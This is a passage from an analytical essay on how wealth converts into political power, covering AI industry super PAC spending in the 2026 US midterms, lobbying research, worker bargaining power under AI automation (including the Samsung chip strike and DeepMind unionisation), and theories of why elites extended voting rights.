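Donors can help a candidate who already agrees with them, or they can give in the hope that the winner will be grateful. Donors like to back people who are going to win anyway, so the fact that winners of US congressional races usually outspend losers doesn't show that the money won them the seat. Steven Levitt (1994) partly avoided this problem by comparing repeat races between the same two candidates, whose personal qualities stayed much the same while their spending changed. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's share of the vote by less than a third of a percentage point.

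Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate of the persuasive effect on voters in US general elections was zero, but they found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

The 2026 results fit this pattern fairly well. Gioino (2026) reports in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that Elon Musk spent more than $200 million trying to elect the Republican Ken Paxton to the Senate from Texas. James Talarico, who made an ad about Musk's ads, beat Paxton by ten points.

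But billionaires in California spent heavily against a ballot measure, and it failed. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of residents with more than $1 billion. Silicon Valley billionaires paid for most of the campaign against it, and 53.8% of voters had opposed it when the Associated Press called the result, according to Inquisitr's *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects* (2026). Opponents outspent supporters more than 10 to 1, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). The governor also opposed the tax, so the money may not have been decisive.

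### The AI industry in the 2026 midterms

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred an associated nonprofit from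 spending the millions it donated on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, however, gave Public First $1 million of his own money.

The table lists some of the races with the most AI money. Its figures come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Money and source | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million, Leading the Future | Defeat Alex Bores | Bores lost |
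| Same primary | About $15 million, Public First | Elect Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million, mainly Leading the Future | Elect Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | $1 million, Alliance for a Better Future | Elect Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 in the primary, Public First | Elect Rhett Marques | Marques lost in November |
| Maine Senate | $810,000, Alliance for a Better Future | Reelect Susan Collins | Collins lost |
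| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 in the primary, Leading the Future | Elect Laurie Buckhout | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000, Public First | Defeat Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

Leading the Future gained little from its success against Bores in New York. Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points, Graham's supporters bought a good deal of advertising for her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, replied effectively by calling her "Data Center Darline".

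These results don't isolate the effect of money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Many of the Republicans whom AI donors backed might have lost with any amount of help.

AI and crypto super PACs spent money in the primaries for 88 of the seats on the November ballot and got the result they wanted in 80, according to White in *Election results*. But most of the candidates they backed were already favorites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the crypto network that AI donors copied, was on the winning side in all 74 races in which it backed a favorite but in only 10 of 18 competitive ones. In Ohio, the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

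A super PAC may not need to win many races if politicians are afraid of it. Brown lost his seat in 2024 after Fairshake spent heavily against him, and the next year 18 Democratic senators voted for a law on stablecoins that the crypto industry wanted. Some of them probably had Brown in mind, though they may also have liked the bill. White thinks that much of Fairshake's leverage came from this fear, and that Brown's return has weakened it. The crypto committees still have money for another attempt, since they spent only about $170 million of roughly $260 million (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*).

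Leading the Future is in a worse position: it ended the campaign with just over $20 million and had reported no new donations for the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The Brockmans had promised $50 million, but Greg Brockman reportedly decided not to give the rest (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*) after OpenAI employees pushed him to back down (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*). In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

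### Lobbying

Lobbyists try to influence politicians who are already in office by offering them information, draft language and help with bills. A legislator with a small staff may find this more useful than a donation. Lobbyists need access to legislators to offer any of this.

Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donors get more access. A political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with constituents who had donated to campaigns. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials attended three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

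Clients also pay lobbyists for their connections. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. These lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% when the senator left office, although they knew as much about policy as before.

It is harder to establish whether access changes the law. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 policy issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Policy usually stayed the same, partly because both sides of a large dispute often have rich allies, as the two AI networks did. It is therefore easier to use money to keep a law than to change it.

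### Holding office and owning media

Some billionaires seek office themselves. Daniel Krcmaric, Stephen Nelson and Andrew Roberts (2023) found that over 11% of the world's billionaires had held or sought political office. These billionaires tended to aim for powerful positions and usually won the elections they entered. That share looks very high compared with the fewer than 2% of Finns who run in a local election, though the billionaire figure covers whole careers rather than a single election.

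Billionaires enter politics at a much higher rate in autocracies than in democracies. In an autocracy, a seat in an official body may let the rulers monitor a billionaire, or let him protect his company from them. It may also have helped him get rich. So the 11% can't be treated simply as the share of billionaires who turned money into power. Wealth doesn't guarantee election in a democracy either. Vivek Ramaswamy spent an estimated $36 million of his own money on the 2026 race for governor of Ohio and lost, and another billionaire, Rick Jackson, lost in Georgia.

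Owners of media can influence what voters hear about. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) compared US towns where cable companies added Fox News early with towns where they added it later. The timing had little to do with local politics. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel than in towns that didn't. That was enough to matter in 2000, when 537 votes decided Florida.

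Buying a news outlet can also change its content. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain (2019) found that after the Sinclair group bought local television stations in 2017, the stations covered more national politics and shifted to the right, compared with others in the same markets. An AI provider could similarly shift a model's answers through the standing instructions it writes, and users would find a change in tone harder to notice because each sees different answers.

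### Governments that need private investment

Charles Lindblom argued in 1977 that business would have a privileged position in politics even if it never lobbied or gave to a campaign. Governments need jobs and tax revenue, which in a market economy depend on investment that officials can encourage but can't order. A government that frightens investors will see growth fall and will probably lose the next election. Officials know this, so they consider what businesses want before anyone makes a threat.

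California's governor, Gavin Newsom, warned that Proposition 40 could drive wealthy residents out of the state. Cities compete to attract companies. When Amazon announced in 2017 that it wanted to build a second headquarters, 238 places applied, many offering tax breaks.

Lindblom's argument is hard to test because, if it is right, policies that would scare investors never get proposed. It can also fit any outcome unless it specifies when business should lose. One answer is that an investment gives its owner leverage only if people want it. A data center creates few permanent jobs and uses a lot of electricity, and in November voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Owners can build elsewhere, but threatening to do so won't sway voters who don't want the data center.

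### Whether policy follows the rich

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) tried to measure the combined effect of all these routes. They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes to US policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

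Middle-income support, considered alone, was associated with adoption. But when Gilens and Page put all the groups into one statistical model, the coefficient for middle-income people fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Going from the lowest to the highest level of support raised the predicted chance of adoption by 3 percentage points for middle-income people and by 76 for the affluent. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that a fifth of affluent people favored and about 45% of those that four-fifths favored.

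The two income groups mostly want the same things. Their preferences have a correlation of 0.78, so the estimates of each group's separate influence depend on a small number of disagreements. The model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Many newspapers nevertheless took the result as proof that the United States is an oligarchy.

Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) reanalyzed the same data. Majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or 90%. On the other 185, the rich got their way about 98 times (53%) and the middle class about 87 times (47%). If coin tosses had decided those 185 outcomes, a gap at least that large would occur nearly half the time.

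Gilens replies that people who get what they want because richer people want it too have no influence of their own, and would find that out as soon as their interests diverged. He has a point, and counting majorities also ignores how strongly each group feels. But if the rich dominated policy, they should win clearly when the groups' majorities disagree, and they don't. This evidence doesn't rule out dominance by the very wealthy, though, because "rich" here means the 90th percentile, a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars.

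 Surveys reach far too few billionaires to measure what they want or how often they get it.

Research on other countries points to a modest advantage for the rich. Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard reviewed 25 studies and found that policy tends to follow the preferences of the affluent somewhat more closely, but that the size of the gap depends heavily on the statistical method. Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell compared opinion and policy across dozens of countries and concluded that the rich have "a slight edge".

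### Laine's argument that AI makes money more powerful

All this evidence comes from a world in which the rich have to hire people to get things done. Rudolf Laine, who writes about the social effects of AI, argued at the end of 2024 that this limits the rich because they often can't tell who is talented, and because the best people are scarce and many of them care more about their own projects than about pay. He gives the example of the Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop and in 1903 beat the government-funded Samuel Langley to powered flight. His modern example is SpaceX, which overtook Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin, though this is weaker evidence because SpaceX had plenty of money from investors and government contracts.

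Laine expects AI that can replace human labor to remove these limits. Once one AI system is an outstanding researcher, anyone who can pay for the chips can run a thousand copies, and none of them will leave to pursue their own projects. An investor who now has to find a gifted founder could pay for hundreds of AI-run companies instead. Money would then buy results more reliably than ever, and talented people without money would lose their main way of moving up. People who were rich when this happened could stay ahead permanently. Laine thinks politics might be among the least affected careers, since people will probably still want human politicians.

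Laine suggests that people will eventually need to augment themselves to keep up, but the rich could buy more augmentation, just as they could buy more compute.

One reply is that when something becomes cheap, value moves to whatever is still scarce. If AI makes skilled work abundant, chips, electricity and rare earths will limit what anyone can do, and their owners will gain at the expense of other rich people. On this view, "capital" is too broad a word, because it covers both an ice cream truck and a rare earth refinery, which won't do equally well. Companies that sell to the public also need customers with money, so they would have reason to oppose owners who don't need those customers. AI may also replace the most expensive labor first, which would help people who could never afford a lawyer.

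Laine answers that chip factories and power stations are capital too, which seems right as far as it goes. The reply shows that some fortunes will shrink and that the rich may quarrel, but a person who owns none of the scarce things gains only if one side needs her support. The reply works better for scarce things that nobody can own, such as votes and public consent. In November, data center companies had money and chips but lacked the neighbors' agreement.

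### When states overrule owners

Governments have sometimes taken on the richest people in their countries and won. In 1911 the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, which ended John D. Rockefeller's control of a monopoly, although he grew richer as the shares of its successor companies rose. Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the country's richest man, in 2003, after he had funded opposition parties. He lost his fortune, and most of his oil company, Yukos, ended up with the state. In 2020 Chinese regulators stopped the stock market listing of Jack Ma's Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after he had criticized them in a speech. He later gave up control of the company.

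These cases show that wealth depends on a state willing to protect it. They offer less support for the hope that governments will spread power more widely. Russian voters gained no influence from the fall of Yukos, and a government with this much power over a billionaire could use it against anyone. Laine also points out that large reductions in inequality have historically followed wars, revolutions, state collapse and plagues, and rarely deliberate political choices.

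### Comparing wealth with ability

The evidence on ability is better in one respect, because the Swedish and Finnish army test scores were recorded before any political career began. No comparable register links wealth to influence. The best experiments on money cover single steps, such as getting a meeting, while studies of policy as a whole rely on correlations that researchers interpret differently. But the army data only show who gets into parliament. They don't show whose wishes become law, which is closer to what people usually mean by political power.

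Nobody can convert a standard deviation of reasoning ability into dollars, so it makes little sense to ask whether reasoning ability or money has the larger effect. The Nordic results also come from elections that cost candidates almost nothing, while most of the research on money comes from the United States.

Money is still easier to spread across campaigns than intelligence is. A clever person can run for only one office at a time and can't lend her mind to someone else's campaign. A donor can back 68 races, lose the most important ones, and try again two years later with money that has since grown. If Laine is right, owners of compute will also be able to lend ability, by giving their best models to the candidates and lobbyists they favor.

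## The leverage of augmented workers who withhold their work

People without great wealth can still put pressure on owners by refusing to work. The best argument that augmentation is a source of power is that it makes this refusal more expensive for the employer, but only while the employer can't get the same work from AI or someone else.

### The Turing Trap

*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that developers who aim to make machines imitate people are making a mistake. If machines do what people already do, employers can replace people, who then lose their bargaining power. The owners might still share the profits, but nobody could stop them from changing their minds later. If machines instead help people do new things, employers still need those people, who can "insist on a share of the value created".

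History supports this argument well, because workers have benefited from machines without having to own them. An employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, and median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and airlines hired more pilots because demand for flights grew.

Brynjolfsson adds that a company can't take knowledge out of a worker's head, so it has to keep her willing to use it, at least until AI extracts that knowledge as he and Hitzig later described.

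*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague and that hardly anyone has tested it. One of Brynjolfsson's examples of augmentation is Amazon, which reinvented the bookstore instead of putting robots behind the counter. The paper asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. A machine can make work more valuable while making the worker easier to replace. Satellite navigation, for example, lets newcomers compete with taxi drivers who spent years memorizing the streets. Similarly, an AI model that lets one lawyer do the work of five augments her but may also replace the other four.

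### How cheaper compute lowers pay

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work, given enough compute. An employer there can get an hour of work from a person or from chips, and won't pay the person more than the chips would cost:

highest hourly wage = compute needed to match an hour of her work × price of compute

Suppose the tax lawyer earns $150 an hour for negotiating with the tax authority, and an AI model would need $300 of compute to do the same hour's work as well. Her pay is safe at that price. If the cost falls tenfold, to $30, her employer won't pay her more than $30, and she loses at least four-fifths of her pay although she is as good as before. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given ability fell 13-fold a year. At that rate, the tenfold fall would take about 11 months, though they measured test scores and not jobs.

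She could switch to other work. If she is also good at calming frightened clients, and matching that skill would take $90 of compute an hour, she could earn up to $90 an hour. The most she can earn depends on whichever of her skills costs the most to copy, even if it isn't the one she trained for.

In Restrepo's model, wages don't fall to zero, because chips that do a person's work can't do anything else at the same time. Workers as a group even earn more than they did before AI, provided that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If they earned less, some of them could go back to producing things the old way. The argument is weaker if they would have to compete with data centers for land and energy, and any particular worker could still take a pay cut.

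A strike fares worse than wages do. As long as some essential work needs people, a general strike can stop the whole economy. Once AI can do all the essential work, people's contribution is simply added to that of the chips. If every kind of work is essential, the result is

output = value of one unit of compute × (total compute + compute needed to match all human work)

If matching all human work would take 100 units of compute and the economy has another 100, a general strike cuts output in half. If it has another 900, the strike cuts output by 10%, and if it has another 9,900, by 1%. Workers' share of income falls in the same way, even if their wages stay the same. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in a future with abundant compute "we would not be missed".

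Workers' leverage also depends on what limits automation during the transition. If chips are the main constraint, AI takes over tasks gradually and wages adjust smoothly. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, people with the last skills that AI lacks can earn a large premium. That premium disappears as soon as AI acquires those skills, so these workers have a reason to bargain early.

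Restrepo assumes competitive markets, in which nobody can stop an employer from using the cheaper option. A union or law that could prevent this would lift the ceiling on wages.

### If the employer turns off the AI

Now suppose the lawyer's implant connects to an AI model that runs on her law firm's chips. She and the model together produce $2,000 of work a day. The firm pays her $800 and keeps $1,200. When she goes on strike, the firm closes her account. She can then earn $100 a day from private clients without AI, or $600 if she has a similar model of her own.

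| Situation during the strike | She loses per day | The firm loses per day | Days until she has lost $14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has her own AI, and the firm's AI can't work without her | $200 | $1,200 | 70 |
| She has no AI, and the firm's AI can't work without her | $700 | $1,200 | 20 |
| She has no AI, and the firm's AI does $1,000 of work a day without her | $700 | $200 | 20 |

Turning off the AI doesn't reduce the strike's cost to the firm, but it cuts the time she can afford to hold out by more than two-thirds. She can still win if the firm needs her back within 20 days. Her position is much worse if the AI can work alone. If it could do more than $1,200 of work a day without her, the firm would make more money during the strike than before it.

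When a crane operator goes on strike, the employer keeps the crane but cannot use it until someone qualified arrives. By contrast, the chips that ran a striking lawyer's AI model can serve a colleague a minute later, or run an agent that has learned from her past work. Augmentation also helps strikebreakers, because a manager with the same model may be able to cover for several strikers.

### Hollywood writers and dockworkers

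Unions have won limits on automation in two recent disputes. About 11,500 film and television writers in the United States went on strike for 148 days, starting in May 2023. The strike lasted so long partly because the studios had finished scripts and old shows to draw on. But AI couldn't yet write a script that a studio would want to film, and US copyright law wouldn't have protected one that AI had written alone. Actors also went on strike in July, which made it much harder to film the finished scripts.

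Under the writers' new contract, AI can't count as a writer, and studios can't use its text as source material to reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios can't require writers to use AI, though writers may use it if the studio agrees. The contract set a minimum number of writers for many shows. It left open whether studios could train models on the writers' scripts, so the studios didn't give up an asset they could one day use to replace the writers.

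Dockworkers won much faster. In October 2024, about 45,000 of them went on strike at ports from Maine to Texas and returned to work after three days with an offer of a 62% raise over six years. They settled the dispute over automation in January, a week before a second strike could have started. The contract keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and lets employers add some new machinery in return for guaranteed jobs.

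Machines can do much of this work, as automated terminals in Rotterdam and Long Beach show. But installing them takes years, and ships were waiting that week. President Biden had also refused to use his legal powers to order the dockworkers back to work. An employer whose staff work at computers may have a much shorter wait, because it can move a task to AI as soon as a good enough model exists. A contract that limits automation would therefore be worth more to the lawyer than to a dockworker, but she would have to win it sooner.

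### Samsung's chip workers

The best recent test involves workers who make the hardware that AI runs on. Samsung is one of only three companies that make high-bandwidth memory, and it had already sold its entire 2026 output of the newest type (Gioino, *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung's memory chip plants*, 2026). When its rival SK Hynix agreed to pay its staff a tenth of its operating profit, Samsung's workers wanted a similar deal. Their union grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026 (JURIST, *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union*, 2026).

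On April 23, many Samsung workers went to a protest and then skipped the night shift. Production fell by 18.4% for memory chips and by 58.1% in the foundry, where Samsung makes chips that other companies design. *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (Jin, 2026) attributes these figures to the union and notes that Samsung declined to comment on them. The Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* explains the gap by differences in automation. Memory lines make large quantities of a few standard products and mostly run themselves, while foundry lines make up to hundreds of designs and need skilled people at many steps.

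Restrepo's theory would predict this difference, since people matter less where machines can do more of the work. But the memory workers still had some power despite automation, because memory chips were so scarce and profitable that losing even a fifth of the output would have been very expensive.

The union then planned an 18-day strike by some 48,000 members. Industry estimates put the possible losses at 30 to 100 trillion won, or about $20 to $67 billion. The low end is roughly 625 million won per striker. Samsung cut production before the strike was due to begin to avoid scrapping half-finished wafers. Tom's Hardware cites an analyst's estimate that the lines would need another two to three weeks to recover after the strike.

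The two sides reached a deal on May 20, the night before the strike was due to start. Reuters' *Samsung shares soar as strike averted* (2026) reports that the union expects special bonuses for chip workers to take up roughly 10.5% of operating profit. The union had asked for 15%, and Samsung had earlier offered 13% for only one year. The workers accepted a smaller percentage in return for a commitment of at least ten years, though the bonuses depend on the division making very high profits. A memory worker with a salary of 80 million won could expect about 626 million won this year, mostly in stock, an amount that happens to be almost the same as the low estimate of the loss per striker.

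The state limited what the workers could do. A court ordered the unions to keep some operations normally staffed during any strike (Financial News, 2026), so they couldn't threaten to let the wafers spoil. The government considered emergency arbitration, which would have banned industrial action for 30 days (ARY News, *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike*). It also helped broker the deal, which members approved on May 27 (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*).

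Success then split the workforce, because the workers with the most leverage had used it for themselves. Chip workers could get bonuses about 100 times as large as those of workers who make phones and other devices, according to South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount* (2026). The union reportedly lost so many members after the deal that it no longer represented a majority (Fan, *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*, 2026). The example still spread, and by July unions in other Korean industries were demanding large bonuses and protection against AI, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026).

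### Staff revolts at AI laboratories

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that by the end of the following Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned. Nobody could have replaced 97% of the staff in time. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

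The employees could make this threat because Microsoft had the chips they needed. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis* reports that, according to their letter, Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees". Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's compute and had rights to its technology. In an interview quoted by Windows Central, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft could carry on if OpenAI disappeared because "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". OpenAI's investors also wanted Altman back. The revolt is good evidence that staff can defeat a board that has formal control, but much weaker evidence that they could defeat the owners of the compute, because those owners were on their side.

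Google DeepMind's staff in London have a harder time gaining leverage by withholding their work, because their employer also owns the chips. Many of them object to its military contracts. In May 2026, two unions asked Google to recognize them as representatives of about 1,000 employees there, according to Fortune (2026). Google declined but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks went badly, and on November 12 the unions asked a government body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

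So far, only individuals have withheld their work. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind in protest at the military contracts (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She published her employment contract, which barred her from ever criticizing the company. DeepMind now plans to change that clause, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), but there is no sign that it will drop the military work.

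A joint strike would hurt the company more. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and hasn't laid anyone off in years. Liguori told her that AI systems need constant maintenance and that the companies "cannot afford strikes". That is probably true of strikes by the engineers who keep a service running. A strike by researchers alone would do damage more slowly, since the existing models would still work. But open-weight models are only some months behind, so a laboratory could lose its lead over them if its research stopped for that long.

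Some DeepMind employees want to unionize before the company can claim that AI could replace them. The organizers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, but DeepMind maintains that even if they win the ballot, they could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay.

### The labor share and hiring in late 2026

The labor share is the part of national income paid for work, with the rest going to owners of capital. One measure of it is employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, which was 49.6% in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The year 2026 is on course to be the first with a share below 50% since records began in 1929.

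This is the direction Restrepo predicts, but it doesn't show that AI is replacing workers. Profits can also rise because chips are scarce, as Samsung's did. The labor share understates how much output workers could stop by striking today. If all US employees stopped work, output would fall by far more than 49.6%, because most machines and data centers still need people.

The hiring data are more worrying for workers who hope to bargain. US payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, although unemployment was only 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The shortfall comes from hires that companies never made, and the study names AI as one possible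 cause. An employer that lets its staff shrink this way becomes less dependent on them without provoking a dispute.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and does a growing share of their research. If 97% of a laboratory's staff walked out today, the few who stayed could get more done than the 23 people who would have been left at OpenAI after a similar walkout in 2023. They would still have to decide which results to trust and which experiments should get chips, so losing the people who make those decisions might hurt the laboratory more than losing a much larger group of programmers.

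### What a successful strike would require

To gain leverage by withholding their work, augmented workers would first have to do work that neither AI nor a colleague with the same AI could take over before the employer ran short of money or customers. Augmentation helps if it makes each person better at something distinctive, but not if it makes them interchangeable.

Strikes also work best when customers need the output immediately and can't easily get it elsewhere. Samsung's workers and the dockworkers were in that position. A strike at Samsung in July 2024, when fewer people took part and memory was less scarce, ended after a few weeks without a deal.

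The strikers would need a way to live and work without the employer's AI. OpenAI's staff had an offer from Microsoft. Other workers could use a rival provider or rent a server to run an open-weight model. A server that can run Kimi, one such model, costs about $58 an hour, so a union would pay roughly $25,000 for 18 days, which is affordable if many members share the cost. People with implants would also need a decoder that the employer couldn't turn off.

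Enough people would have to join, and they would have to stay together after the first good offer. Unions are weak in the occupations that AI is changing fastest. Steinhorn cites figures showing that 3.7% of US workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% in other occupations. The law would also have to let them strike over the issues they care about, and for long enough to matter.

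Even a strike that met all these conditions might work only once, since the employer would have a strong reason to automate the work before the next one. Workers therefore do better to ask for things that will keep some value once they are easier to replace. The writers and dockworkers won limits on automation that last until their contracts expire. Samsung's chip workers will get most of their bonuses in company stock, so those who keep it will still own part of the company if machines later replace them.

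## What happens to political rights when rulers need less labor

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which may be part of why ordinary people won political rights and have kept them. If AI takes over most human work, people could lose leverage over their rulers as well as their employers.

Needing people's labor doesn't by itself lead rulers to grant them rights. Slave owners badly needed their slaves' work. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that where land is plentiful and workers scarce, landowners have a strong reason to tie workers to the land by force, as they did in Russia. People gain power from being needed only if they can refuse, leave or revolt. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that industrialization made this easier by bringing workers together in cities while states came to rely on their taxes and military service.

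### Why elites extended the vote

Rich elites have sometimes let poor people vote, even though poor voters tend to tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites did this to prevent revolution, because they had no other way to make a believable promise to share their wealth.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can revolt in some years but not in others. When a revolt threatens, the elite can hand out money or extend the vote. Handing out money costs the elite less, but the poor know the payments will stop once the threat passes. If the poor can vote, they can also set taxes in years when they can't revolt.

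Suppose 90% of people are poor and earn 50 a year, while the rich earn 550, which makes the average 100. Taxes can't exceed 40%, because above that everyone would switch to informal work that the state can't tax. A 40% tax, shared out equally, raises a poor person's income from 50 to 70. A revolution would destroy 46% of the economy, but the poor would seize the rest and have 60 each. If q is the chance that a revolt is possible in any year, and the elite pays only when it is, a patient poor person can expect an average yearly income of

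50 + 20 × q

This is more than the 60 from a revolution only if q is above one half. If the threat is rarer, payments can't prevent a revolution, so the elite extends the vote, which gives the poor 70 every year. The rich then get 370 instead of 550, but a revolution would have left them with nothing.

Rulers respond to a frequent threat of revolution by redistributing money, and extend the vote when the threat is only occasional. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote.

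The British record fits the theory well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the electoral reform of 1831, opposed universal suffrage and said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in London's Hyde Park in 1866 came a year before the next reform, which raised the electorate from 1.4 to 2.52 million. Fear of revolution also spread between countries. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

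von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries where many citizens own guns are no more likely to be democracies. That is weak evidence, since crowds and strikes can threaten a government without guns. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves accept that changing values, rivalry within elites and pressure from the middle class also played a part, especially in winning women the vote.

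The model does not include strikes. The poor have power because they can revolt, so replacing police and soldiers with AI would matter more than replacing workers. If automated security forces cut what the poor could expect to get by revolting from 60 to below 50, the elite would no longer have to offer them anything. Automation could also strengthen the poor by making the rich richer, because the poor would then have more to gain from a revolt.

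The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted. France is an exception in Acemoglu and Robinson's own account. It introduced universal male suffrage after the 1848 revolution, but took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850.

### Soldiers and taxes

Conscription could have helped men win the vote because governments felt they owed a say to men they forced to risk their lives, or because they feared that armed men would turn on them. Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tried to distinguish these explanations. If governments were repaying a debt, they should have extended the vote during wars, when soldiers were risking their lives. Fear should instead have led them to extend it just after wars, when the soldiers came home, and to make other democratic reforms too.

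Ingesson and colleagues examined 1,371 cases, each covering one country in one year, in which some men still couldn't vote. Governments extended the vote in 47 of them. Conscription made this more likely, but only in wartime, and it had no connection with other democratic reforms. This suggests that governments extended the vote more to reward service than out of fear, but with only 47 extensions, a few large wars could have shaped the result.

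Mass armies also changed who paid taxes. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, found that large tax increases on the rich accompanied mass mobilization for war, and that neither universal suffrage nor left-wing government had the same effect without war. In the advanced economies that mobilized for the First World War, the top income tax rate rose from 4% in 1913 to 63%, according to The New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*. These findings are hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Robinson's view that the vote itself brings redistribution.

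The need for soldiers has since fallen. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, attribute the rise of mass armies to railroads, which could move and supply them, and their decline to weapons that strike precisely from a distance. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting young men for Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. But many rich countries cut their top tax rates steeply in the following decades. There were other reasons for those cuts, but the voting rights that came with mass armies seem to have been harder to reverse than the high tax rates.

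### The intelligence curse

In The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the position of whoever is in charge. If AI produces most of the revenue, the first reason disappears. Parents might still prefer human teachers, for example, but the government would have no financial reason to pay for schools.

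Drago and Laine compare this future with rentier states, which live largely off oil or minerals. Oil provides about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway. In the average OECD country, all corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine would take it as a sign of the curse if taxes on AI companies grew to the share of revenue that oil provides in oil states. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies.

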